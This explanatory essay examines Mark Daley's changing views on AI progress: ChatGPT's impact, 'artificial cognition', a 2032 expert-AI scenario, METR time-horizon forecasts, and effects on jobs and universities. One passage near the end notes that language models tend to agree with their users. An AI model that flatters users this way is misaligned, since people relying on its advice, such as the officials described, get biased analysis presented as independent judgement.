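# Mark Daley on the pace of AI progress and the prospect of general AI

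## Who is Mark Daley, and how did ChatGPT change his expectations?

Mark Daley is a computer scientist at Western University in London, Ontario. Since 15 October 2023 he has also been its chief AI officer, with a five-year term and a seat on the senior executive. According to Inside Higher Ed (2023), he was probably the first person to hold such a post across a whole university. He often speaks and writes about how fast artificial intelligence is improving, and his own expectations have changed greatly. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he did not expect to see machines that good before he retired, and perhaps not in his lifetime. In a 2026 essay he asks readers to suppose that by spring 2032 AI can do research from start to finish better than people can.

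### From theorems to the brain

Daley began by studying composition at the Berklee School of Music in Boston, then left to become a mathematician and computer scientist. He took a bachelor's degree at Western in 1999 and a doctorate in computer science in 2003, and joined the faculty the next year. He told Farrow (2020), in *Nodes, edges, and the best career decision I ever made*, that his early papers were mostly theorem followed by proof. They dealt with abstract computation, in which an input is transformed into an output. Then he started to see the same pattern in living things and to model biological processes as computations. He credited this outlook to Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of the theory of computation.

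Daley turned next to the brain because he regarded it as the outstanding example of evolved computation. In 2011, already a tenured professor, he emailed the neuroscientist Mel Goodale to ask about doing a master's degree on his next sabbatical. Goodale answered within 15 minutes. Daley took the sabbatical in 2012, according to Barss and Ferguson's *The Future of AI*, an interview for Western's alumni magazine, and Western lists the degree under the same year.

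Someone who thinks the brain computes has no reason in principle to doubt that a machine could think. But that view doesn't imply a date, and Daley's public remarks before ChatGPT didn't give one either. In Research2Reality's *Crunching the Numbers on Mental Illness* (2015), he called the brain incredibly complex and said only that science might be ready to start making progress on it. Anyone who thought machine intelligence would follow from an understanding of the brain would have expected a long wait. At about the same time, Research2Reality asked him about the future of his field. He hoped to see "big data" reduced to "small insights", meaning a few equations that describe a great many observations and predict new ones. The systems that later surprised him are nearly the opposite, with billions of fitted numbers and no short set of rules that anyone can read off.

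He was well placed to see them coming. From August 2020 to August 2022 he was vice-president of research at CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that funds long-term science. The Canadian government had chosen it in 2017 to lead what CIFAR (2020) calls the world's first national AI strategy. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, co-directed one of its programmes, and Daley told Barss and Ferguson it had been a privilege to observe it. He was not building large language models himself. Western University's *Mark Daley*, a biography from those years, lists his research areas as natural computing, the modelling of biological systems, AI and theoretical computer science.

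Daley returned to Western's administration in September 2022 as chief digital officer. The July announcement in Western News (2022) quotes him calling technology "just a tool and an enabler" and does not mention AI. Thirteen months after he started, he had the AI post. Western News (2026) still gave him that title this May, when he was vice-chair of an AI task force for Ontario's universities. He also publishes a free Substack newsletter, *Noetic Engines*. Reletter's *Noetic engines* listing gives its theme as rethinking intelligence, knowledge and what makes us human. He has also written essays for magazines, including *Rethinking the role of higher education in an AI-integrated world* in University Affairs.

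### What arrived in November 2022

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Warden (2024) points out in *The Long, Strange Journey of Language Models* that language models used to be one processing step inside larger systems, and nobody treated them as a general solution.

To train a language model, software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then checks which token did come next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. It repeats this across billions or trillions of tokens. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts again. Predicting the next token is nearly trivial after "the capital of France is",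 but the reliable way to predict what follows "17 × 24 =" is to do the multiplication. People who argue about these models disagree about how much a system must be able to do in order to predict well.

OpenAI had offered language models to software developers since 2020. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which let anyone use one through a chat window. It had also trained the model further on human feedback. Daley later explained to Western News that in this method people talk to the system and tell it when a reply is unacceptable, and the system updates. People with no technical knowledge could now ask for something in ordinary language and usually get a reply that fitted the request. Within about a week, Western University was offering Daley to reporters as an expert on large language models, in *Western experts available to speak on the implications of new AI technologies* (2022). His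 colleague Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI, was less impressed. He told CTV News, in *'The textbook definition of plagiarism'*, that a colleague called the chatbot "auto-correct on steroids".

ChatGPT also revived talk of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. McGill University slides from 2016 define it as a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, while looser definitions require only most such tasks. According to the slides, nobody knows how far off AGI is. They also list researchers, scientists, artists and musicians among the people whose jobs were safe for now, which gives a fair idea of what informed people expected at the time. In a September 2023 news article that Mount Royal University reposted, Daley said of ChatGPT that some kinds of intellectual labour "that we thought weren't automatable all of a sudden are automatable".

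### "More like the discovery of fire"

Western News interviewed Daley that same month, when the university announced his appointment, and asked whether he had expected AI to advance so rapidly. He said that although he had worked on neural computation for most of his career, he "didn't imagine AI getting to the point it is at right now" within his lifetime, or that he had thought it might come after he retired. He also said he sympathised with people outside the field who felt it had come out of nowhere. A few weeks later he told Inside Higher Ed that after 20 years in the field, "even I was shocked".

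Daley's surprise was about the AI of 2023. In these interviews, he did not call ChatGPT a general intelligence or predict when one would arrive. His picture of the brain already allowed for machines that could do such things, but he had expected them to take decades. Because he had seen the research up close, his misjudgment is some evidence about the pace of progress. It does not show how fast the next stage will go, and he could overestimate the pace next time.

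Daley was bolder about how much AI would matter. People were comparing it to the internet and the steam engine, and he thought those comparisons legitimate but too small: "I think this is more like the discovery of fire." He did not explain why, and he offered no way to check a judgement about consequences that had mostly not happened yet. He could point to a smaller example. He had just visited a master's class in environment and sustainability whose students had 45 minutes to write a 15-page report on a local company's practices, using ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing. Every group finished, and he found two of the reports impressive.

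In 2023, Daley said in an article reposted by Mount Royal University that the generative AI then available was "the worst we're ever going to work with for the rest of our lives". His forecast that AI would improve has held so far, though it did not include a rate of improvement.

Daley ended the Western News interview by calling himself an optimist who believes in human agency. That belief in human agency explains a remark from December 2023 that seems at odds with his talk of fire. In *Engaging Experts To Inform The Law On Artificial Intelligence*, Khan (2023), a lawyer, asked him about students who cheat with chatbots. Daley replied that AI is "still just a technology", like a ballpoint pen, and that a human is still choosing to cheat. He had said nearly the same of technology in general in July 2022. So ChatGPT changed his opinion of what machines can do, but not his opinion of who is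 responsible for it. These opinions are easy to reconcile when a person starts each task and checks the result, but harder to reconcile when a system acts for long stretches without anyone watching.

### Artificial cognition

Much of the alumni magazine interview is older than its publication date suggests. It appeared in Western Alumni Magazine's *Spring 2024* issue and, at greater length, on the magazine's website. The passages on Daley's surprise, on fire and on jobs repeat the September 2023 interview word for word, so they record what he thought then. Other parts are new, including an answer that dates from January 2024 or later, since in it he mentions a faked message from Joe Biden to voters in the New Hampshire primary.

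The web version also includes a second answer about the pace of progress, in which Daley goes further than in the first, saying, "I don't think anyone could have predicted it." He attributes the advance to huge investment and rapid gains in computing power. These explanations weaken his claim, because spending and computing power had been growing visibly for years, and someone who had taken the trends seriously could have predicted a good deal.

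Barss and Ferguson asked Daley whether the models know what they are talking about, and his answer also appears only on the web. He said that they don't think exactly as people do, but that they do something close enough to cognition that he is "happy to call it artificial cognition". He considers them "more than just a big lookup table" because they synthesise something new from existing documents. When writing a grant application, he would tell the model to review it as the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a reader he would have dreaded, and it found connections he had missed.

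The point about the lookup table is the safest part. It recalls a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which stores every sensible conversation in advance and looks up its next line. Few people would call such a machine intelligent, however well it talked. Language models cannot work like that because there are too many possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{20}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, or about $10^{94}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be $10^{20}$ prompts, about ten million times the number of tokens in a very large training set. A model that handles ordinary requests must therefore work out most of its answers.

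Calling that process cognition commits Daley to more. He must believe that cognition depends on what a system does with information, whatever it is made of, which is how he had viewed the brain for years. He must also expect models to handle problems whose answers they have never seen, and to do so in ways that measurably resemble human thinking in some respect. He need not say that they are conscious. However, "close enough" is vague, and the term "artificial cognition" is contested. Daley applied it to the chatbots of 2024, whereas *Artificial Cognition*, from the Geneva foundation GESDA, which tracks emerging science, uses it for machines that perceive, remember, reason and solve problems across many domains. *Artificial Cognition* also reports a debate over whether language models are even a significant step towards such machines.

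Many people disagree with Daley, including some at other Canadian universities. The University of Alberta's *About Generative AI*, a guide for staff and students, says that ChatGPT does not reason, or think for itself in a manner akin to human cognition. The deepest argument on that side comes from the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rule book. Chinese characters come in through a slot, the book tells him which characters to send back, and people outside believe they are writing to a fluent speaker, though the man understands nothing. Searle concluded that handling symbols by rule is never enough for understanding. A model that has only ever worked on sequences of tokens looks very like the man in the room. If Searle is right, computation alone could not amount to a mind, and this is the objection to which Daley's position is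 most vulnerable. No test score can rebut it, because the room passes every test by design.

A critic can also accept everything Daley says about lookup tables and still deny that language models have cognition. *Intelligence Minus Cognition*, from the newsletter Good Internet, treats the models as archives that can be interpolated to produce text that falls between things people have written. On this account, such a system has intelligence but no cognition, even though it gives answers that nobody stored.

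Defenders of machine understanding usually reply to Searle that the man is only part of the room. The whole room might understand Chinese even if he does not, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands it. Neither side has persuaded the other in more than forty years. Daley could more easily reply that cognition does not require understanding in Searle's sense. In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, the literary scholar Hayles notes that research on nonconscious cognition is well under way, in people and in other forms of life, and that some now argue that plants, cells and robots have cognitive abilities. A definition of cognition broad enough to include all of these could also include a chatbot.

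There is also experimental evidence. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking, and have devised puzzles that catch people relying on the fast kind. In one famous puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Antikythera's *Generality* reports that when researchers gave language models tests of this type, models that had to answer at once tended to take the same shortcuts as people. Prompting them to write out intermediate steps made them work more like people thinking slowly.

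The shared mistakes are weak evidence for Daley's view, because the training text contains many examples of people making them, and of this very puzzle. The intermediate steps are better evidence. Writing them out improves models' accuracy on many reasoning problems, and it would help little if the models were only retrieving answers. This supports the idea that the models do something like thinking, in the practical sense Daley seems to have meant. It doesn't settle whether they understand, which is what the interviewers had asked him. His later case for taking expert-level AI seriously depends instead on whether machines can answer hard research questions correctly, which they could do even if Searle was right.

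## Why does Daley take expert-level AI by 2032 seriously?

In 2025 Daley began giving a talk called "Eight Billion Geniuses: Life in a Post-Anthropocentric Intelligence Paradigm". He spoke to a staff association at Western on 9 April, according to PMA's *Eight Billion Geniuses*. Toronto Metropolitan University (2025) listed the talk as a keynote, as did BCNET, which runs a computer network for universities and colleges in British Columbia.

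The abstract starts with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the top Go player Lee Sedol in 2016, then moves to recent results in mathematics, science and the arts, including the discovery of new antibiotics. Daley then describes a future of "commoditized intelligence", in which advanced AI is available to nearly everyone, and asks what you would do with an army of genius assistants. Some of these milestones are better evidence for that future than others. Most expert work has no measure of success as clear as those in Go, where a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from who won, or in antibiotic discovery, where a laboratory can test whether a molecule kills bacteria.

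Daley had been moving toward this view for some time. In the early 2024 alumni interview published by Western University, he said that AI was already "accelerating research" and had written most of several papers. That autumn he told his newsletter's readers that AI was now in their labs and that the revolution was coming "ready or not", as Reletter's listing shows. OpenAI had just released o1, the first widely available reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers), but the listing's short summaries don't mention it. Neither the interview nor the talk's abstract gives a date or a probability for AGI.

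### One plausible future

Daley's early 2026 essay in University Affairs gives a year for expert-level AI, which he took from another source. He begins by saying that universities have spent their energy on students who cheat with chatbots, when expertise itself may become cheap and abundant. He writes that this is "not, of course, a prophecy". He thinks of the future as a portfolio of possibilities and wants to explore one that people dismiss too often.

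The 2032 date comes from a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Daley asks readers to suppose that it is roughly right and that it is now spring 2032. In this scenario, an AI system can read the literature, design experiments, write and run the code, fix the instruments, analyse the results, draft the paper and answer the reviewers, then start again. Anyone can rent its judgement about what is true and what to do next. Facts had been easy to get for centuries, he says, but the human brain had been the only scalable source of such judgement.

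Daley supposes that expert-level AI will arrive by 2032 rather than forecasting it, so his scenario can't be wrong in the way a forecast can. But he also devotes a section to evidence that the scenario is plausible, and readers can check that evidence. He gives no probability of his own and never uses the term AGI.

Daley expects change to come "gradually, then suddenly", a phrase he takes from Hemingway. He had already used it in the title of a talk listed on *Morning Keynote Speaker*, a page from OISE, the University of Toronto's education school. The phrase describes some changes well, but only in hindsight, because a long stretch of unimpressive signs can also end without the expected change.

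### Computing power, code and an olympiad

Daley's main evidence is that AI systems have kept improving as developers gave them more computation, data and training. He cites "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who later won the Turing Award. Sutton pointed out that in chess, Go, speech and vision, programs built on human knowledge had repeatedly lost to more general methods that relied on search or learning and used far more computing power.

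This is a good reason not to expect progress to wait for a theory of the mind, but a weaker reason to expect expert-level AI by 2032, because Sutton's lesson is about which methods win in the long run, not how soon they win. Sutton also doesn't think language models are the winning method. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn to imitate what people have written, when they should learn from the consequences of their own actions.

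Daley finds a similar idea in "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence", which the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in the 1970s. On Daley's reading, intelligence in animals and machines depends on the amount of computation and needs no special structure. Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Kokotajlo and his colleagues think such forecasts have held up surprisingly well compared with what most people believed at the time. That seems fair, but a method that can miss by decades doesn't give much support to a forecast that names a particular spring.

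Daley also points to progress in coding. He says that within a year or two, coding systems went from fancy autocomplete to AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can write tests, run them and revise the program when they fail. He also cites Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who called 2025 a threshold year for such tools, though Karpathy told Patel that October that AGI was still about a decade away. Daley treats code as a leading indicator for other kinds of work. It may be one, but code came first because an agent can find out within seconds that a program has failed its tests. Fields where feedback takes months could lag far behind.

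His last example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. It has six problems worth seven points each. Experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of them and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. About a tenth of the contestants won gold. Daley grants that an olympiad score "is not a research programme", but adds that it isn't nothing either. He is right on both points, because the problems were new to the models, but their setters already knew that each had a solution a teenager could find in a few hours.

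### Who measured the speed-up, and what happens in 2032

Daley relies on two other groups for evidence of the pace of progress, and he misdescribes something in each case. He credits METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, with the December 2025 report *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which is actually by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index, and it found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. It also noted a 40% acceleration in METR's own measurements from October 2024, which may be why Daley mixed up the names.

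The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, because the speed-up is real. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to past data and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, apparently due to reasoning models. Epoch AI reports that since the first reasoning model came out, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without the extra reasoning.

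Daley's other slip matters more. He says the AI Futures Model predicts that AI systems will become better AI researchers than any human around 2032, including in "research taste", the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. But the model's headline date of 2032 was for an earlier milestone, the full automation of coding.

In the model's first stage, the forecasters extend METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that agents can do, and guess how long a task an AI must handle before it could replace a company's whole coding staff. They then adjust for slower growth in computing power, AI's help with AI research, and the possibility that each doubling of task length comes sooner than the last. The second stage runs from automated coding to an AI whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. Its length depends on how good the AI's taste is at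 the start, how fast it improves, and how much the faster coding helps when experiments are still limited by computing power. AI can do all of AI research without people only after this stage. Matching top experts at nearly every intellectual task comes later still, and the AI Futures Project calls its link from AI research to those general abilities very rough.

So Daley moved the date by one stage, and perhaps by two, since his examples include a manufacturer seeking advice on materials and an official seeking advice on treaties. Still, his year was not unreasonable. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was late 2029, which left more than two years for research taste to catch up. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gives 2034 as the revised forecast for superintelligence, and an AI that surpasses every human researcher would have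 to arrive before that. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses a simpler version of the model and comes closer to what Daley described. Its median for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, under assumptions its author calls deliberately conservative.

These forecasts have moved a lot. The December 2025 model put automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had in April, mostly because the forecasters corrected how they had modelled AI's contribution to AI research. Three months later, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything became about a year and a half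 earlier. In a later update, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again and said it felt somewhat more confident. Anyone who took Daley's scenario seriously in January 2026 because of this group had more reason to do so by the summer, although forecasts that shift by years within months are a poor basis for a deadline.

### Extending the curve to April 2032

Most of these forecasts rest on what METR calls a time horizon. METR gives agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. It then fits a curve to the agent's results. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the agent's chance of success is

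$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = H$, the chance is one half, so $H$ is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks by human working time. An agent with a five-hour horizon may finish in minutes.

From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recently it has doubled about every four. Epoch reported the speed-up in December 2025, 76 months before April 2032. Over that period the horizon would grow $2^{76/7}$, or about 1,850-fold, at the slower rate and $2^{76/4}$, or about 520,000-fold, at the faster one. METR measured a horizon of just under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model in late 2025. The table starts from five hours and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

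| Doubling time | Growth by April 2032 | 50% time horizon in April 2032 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | about 1,850-fold | 4.6 working years |
| 4 months until the end of 2027, then 7 | about 11,000-fold | 28 working years |
| 4 months | about 520,000-fold | 1,300 working years |

The middle row follows a rule of thumb from the AI Futures Project that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The faster trend was at most two years old in December 2025. Kokotajlo also expected it to slow. He thought it came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and that companies could not sustain the increase once this training used most of their computing power.

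Even the slowest row gives a horizon about as long as a doctorate, which is why Daley can say the trend would have startling consequences if it even roughly continued. But the last row is hard to interpret, since no person has ever done a task that takes 1,300 years. Nobody could measure such a horizon either, because METR has to pay people to do the tasks first. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have to give up on measuring horizons by 2027.

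The horizon is also much shorter at a higher success rate. METR put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at about half an hour, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon grew at the slower rate, it would reach about five months by April 2032, compared with 4.6 years at 50%. Failures matter less when someone can spot them. With an easy and reliable check, an agent that succeeds half the time can make five attempts and get at least one right 97% of the time, provided the attempts are independent. Without a check, a project that needs ten steps in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, will succeed about once in a thousand tries.

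Nobody knows how long a horizon is enough. Kokotajlo wondered whether an AI would need an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years to replace a company's coders. Starting from half an hour, a one-month horizon arrives in late 2028 if the doubling time is four months and in late 2030 if it is seven. A 100-year horizon arrives in early 2032 or late 2036. The same measurements therefore fit a wait of three years or of eleven for coding alone.

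### His doubts, and those of the forecasters

Daley lists several ways the scenario could fail. Progress could stall for lack of data or energy, or because better algorithms get harder to find. Regulation, liability and public distrust could keep people from using the systems. The systems could stay brittle, failing unpredictably where mistakes have serious consequences. Research taste could prove "more stubbornly human" than forecasters expect, because it depends on experience and values. He calls all of these plausible but doesn't say how likely each one is. Regulation differs from the rest because it could stop a university or a ministry from using an AI researcher without stopping anyone from building one.

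The AI Futures Project's first two updates of 2026 moved its forecast dates earlier, whereas signs of a plateau would have moved them later. Its forecasters had allowed for a plateau. In December 2025, Lifland set his own dates about a year and a half later than the model's, partly because good training data might run short, and Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

Kokotajlo wrote for the AI Futures Project that he was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current AI, because the field had overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. But he took seriously the claims that models might still be far behind people in learning continually from experience and in learning from small amounts of data. Both limits bear on Daley's worry about brittleness, since a researcher has to learn from the failure of an experiment that nobody has run before.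 Kokotajlo wasn't sure, though, that AI had to overcome either limit before it could greatly speed up AI research.

The AI Futures Project estimated how fast AI's research taste would improve by analogy with how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various measures. Daley suggests that taste might depend on lived experience and values, in which case the estimate could be much too high. Even at the estimated rate, better taste alone did not produce runaway progress in the model's median case. Once AI did all the research, each doubling of the speed-up it provided would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings came faster and faster instead.

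Daley's own evidence doesn't show that AI can choose good research questions, because METR's tasks and the olympiad's problems test whether a model can finish work that someone else has set. Companies are trying to go further. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to the Irish Examiner. But having that goal doesn't show that such a system will have good taste in choosing questions.

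This doubt matters most to Daley's scenario. If AI could do all the coding by 2032 but people still had to choose the experiments, researchers would work much faster and still be needed. The manufacturer in his scenario would still have a reason to call a professor.

### Is it better to prepare too early?

Daley's final argument, which doesn't depend on the forecast being right, is that universities lose less by preparing too early than too late. If the scenario is too aggressive, he says, they will have spent some time thinking about how to adapt, but if it is too conservative, they will have wasted time they cannot recover.

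Preparation is worthwhile when $pB > C$, where $p$ is the probability that the change comes early, $B$ is the loss that preparation would prevent, and $C$ is the cost of preparing. If a university has a one-in-ten chance of facing the scenario, and preparation would save it $20 million in that case, it should be willing to spend up to $2 million. A working group, some trial projects and a plan for several possible futures would cost much less than that, and Daley's argument supports them even if he is quite wrong about the date.

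The argument does not justify a $10 million reorganisation unless the probability is above one half. Closing a department or signing a long contract with an AI company can be hard to undo, so acting too early can also do lasting harm. The argument also assumes that people know which preparations would help. A university that spent years preparing for the wrong kind of AI would pay $C$ and get little of $B$. The same reasoning applies to pandemics, falling enrolment and cuts in public funding, so Daley still needs his evidence about the pace of AI to show why expert-level AI deserves more of a university's limited attention than those risks do.

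## What does he think cheap, capable AI would do to jobs and universities?

In early 2024 Daley thought AI would help people do their jobs rather than take them. Some companies were laying off staff, hoping to replace them with AI, and he told Barss and Ferguson that this was a mistake: "That day might come, but this is not that day." He thought other companies would keep their people and have them work with AI on everything. AI would take over drudgery such as routine correspondence, leaving people to work on harder problems. He added that every new technology in history had created more jobs than it eliminated.

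The experience of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, later gave his view some support. In February 2024 Klarna announced that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service, and said the company was hiring people again. Simon Blanchette, a management lecturer, says in McGill University's *Canadian employers risk 'doing layoffs with extra steps' without AI workforce planning* (2026) that employers who bring in AI without planning for their workforce lose expertise they will need later. Both cases show managers adopting AI too early or too carelessly, which fits "not that day" but doesn't show whether AI will eventually be able to replace those workers.

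### Ten times more productive

Daley said in University Affairs' *Western appoints first-ever chief AI officer* that GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, made him "10 times more productive as a developer".

Controlled experiments have found much smaller effects. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers to write a small web server, and those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for the rest. Cui and colleagues (2024) studied almost 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by 26%. In 2025, METR found the opposite effect among 16 experienced developers doing 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, its estimates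 suggested a modest speed-up, but the result was unreliable because many developers would not submit tasks they might have to do without AI.

A tenfold gain is hard to reach for a simple reason. If a fraction $f$ of a job is coding, and AI makes that part $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Someone who spends half the day coding can at most double their output, even if AI writes the code instantly. A tenfold gain requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work. A professor writing short new programs for his own use might sometimes get near that, but a 2023 autocomplete tool could not have done that for a typical programmer. The agents of 2026 do a much larger part of the job, so the tenfold figure is less far-fetched now than when he gave it.

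The figure also makes his optimism about layoffs harder to justify. If programmers became ten times as productive, a tenth as many could write the same amount of software, so avoiding layoffs would require demand to grow tenfold. Cheaper software does attract new buyers, but demand may not grow that much.

### Who gets the new jobs?

Daley's claim about history is roughly right for whole economies. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that didn't exist in 1940. The claim is less true of the workers a machine displaces. When American telephone companies brought in automatic dialling, young women who would once have become operators found other work. But Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found that women already working as operators were more likely to be in worse-paid jobs, or out of work, ten years later.

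In the past, machines saved customers money, which they spent elsewhere. That spending created new work, and it went to people because each machine could do only a few things. If AI can pick up the new work as fast as people can, the jobs no longer have to go to people, and history isn't much of a guide. Economists reply that computing power is limited, so it makes sense to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. That might keep people employed, but it doesn't protect their pay. If an AI can write a report for $5 and a person needs ten hours, a client who is happy with the AI's report won't pay the person more than 50 cents an hour.

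Some work might survive because customers want a person to do it. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, an informal essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human jobs would remain even if AI outperformed people at all physical and mental labour. A reader who commented on Daley's essay in University Affairs suggested that a set list Peter Gabriel had used on stage would be worth more than an identical page from a home printer. Preferences like this could protect musicians, and perhaps teachers, but would do little for someone who writes market summaries.

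In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists Autor and Thompson (2026) examine how AI affects the value of expertise, not just the number of jobs, in scenarios that run from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labour. They had earlier compared accounting clerks with inventory clerks, both of whom lost routine tasks to computers. The accounting clerks' remaining work demanded more expertise, so fewer people could do it and wages rose, while the inventory clerks' remaining work demanded less, so more people could do it and wages fell. The AI Daley described in early 2024, which clears away correspondence and forms, would put professionals in the accounting clerks' position, but an AI that supplies the judgement, as in his spring-2032 scenario, would put them in the inventory clerks' position.

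By 2025 he was working through that second possibility himself. In Western University's *Research and the commodification of intelligence*, he imagines a 2030 in which every researcher has brilliant AI as cheap as cloud storage, and stresses that this is a thought experiment and not a forecast. He assumes that AI's research ability doubles every 16 months while its price falls. What happens to human researchers then depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how readily a laboratory swaps people for AI as AI gets cheaper. When $\sigma$ is above 1, the demand for human research labour halves every

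$$T = \frac{16}{\sigma - 1} \text{ months}$$

until it reaches a floor set by safety rules, oversight and physical tasks. With $\sigma = 2$ it halves every 16 months, and with $\sigma = 1.1$ it takes more than 13 years. Below 1, people and AI need each other, and cheaper AI leads the laboratory to spend a larger share of its budget on people. So Daley's optimism of early 2024 and his bleak scenario of 2025 differ mainly over one number, which nobody has measured for research. His evidence that it is high includes an OpenAI system that solved all 12 problems in a university programming contest. That shows AI can do some tasks that researchers do, but not how easily a laboratory could manage without the researchers.

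In his model, people early in their academic careers bear the burden. Tenured professors come to manage AI, and grants go increasingly to people who already have them. Junior professors fall behind, research assistantships shrink to the minimum that regulations require, and doctoral students mostly teach. Daley calls this a "dystopian nightmare" that universities and funders could still prevent, for example by requiring more human oversight or rewarding quality over volume.

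Employment data from 2025 give some reason to worry about beginners outside universities too. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady, and the losses came mainly where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Richard Locke, the dean of MIT's business school, said that top consulting firms and investment banks were hiring fewer of its graduates because AI had automated some tasks, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025).

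Other studies found little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1%. That October, Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole. These results can all be true, since a fall in entry-level hiring in a few professions barely changes a national average. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring also hurt young applicants in those years, so AI may be only part of the cause. None of the studies covers the much more capable agents of late 2026.

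### Renting an expert

Universities train those beginners and also sell expertise directly, so cheap AI threatens them in two ways. Daley was writing about this by December 2024, in *What if intelligence were free?*, a newsletter post from the day OpenAI released the full version of o1. He argued that research universities depend on brainpower being scarce, and that if it stopped being scarce, even the doctorate might become a curiosity. As a remedy he proposed ambitious physical projects, because although anyone with a good enough AI might design a fusion reactor, building one would still take special facilities and a great deal of coordination.

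His 2026 essay in University Affairs considers the clients who come to universities for expert advice. A manufacturer that wants advice on a new materials process now consults a professor and perhaps a graduate student. In the scenario, it asks its own AI first, because the AI is cheaper and can explore a huge number of designs overnight, and the professor becomes at best a "second opinion". When a deputy minister at Global Affairs Canada needs a quick synthesis of trade-offs, historical parallels and treaty implications, an AI that has read all the published research supplies it faster than any faculty member could.

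The manufacturer's case depends on what the firm lacks. If the answer is in the literature, the AI is easily the better choice. If someone has to fire the alloy and examine it under an electron microscope, the firm may still need the university's laboratory, as Daley's 2024 post implies. Errors in the deputy minister's treaty analysis may be harder to notice than a flaw in an alloy, and could go undetected for years, which weakens a case that seems strong because the product is only text. Daley suggests that the AI would be less attached to its prior opinions, but this is doubtful because language models pick up biases from their training and tend to agree with the user.

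Neither client pays most of a university's bills. Ontario's universities get most of their money from tuition and government grants, so losing consulting work would weaken their authority before it did much harm to their finances. The larger financial danger is that students might stop paying for expertise that employers can rent.

Daley expects such losses to come "gradually, then suddenly", which is how a Hemingway character says he went bankrupt. Steady progress can produce a sudden change if clients share a threshold. Suppose the error rate of AI advice starts at 40% and halves every year, and every client switches once it reaches 5%. Universities would lose all their clients at once after three years. If clients have different thresholds, because an advertising agency can tolerate mistakes that an aircraft maker can't, the decline is gradual. Daley worries about a sudden loss because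 universities decide slowly, through committees and senates. He defends that slowness in normal times because it makes decisions legitimate, but it would leave universities little chance to react after the drop.

### Four functions that AI might not replace

Daley argues in the essay that universities do more than produce analysis. He lists four other functions that depend on law, trust or physical presence: granting credentials, forming judgement, convening people and being accountable.

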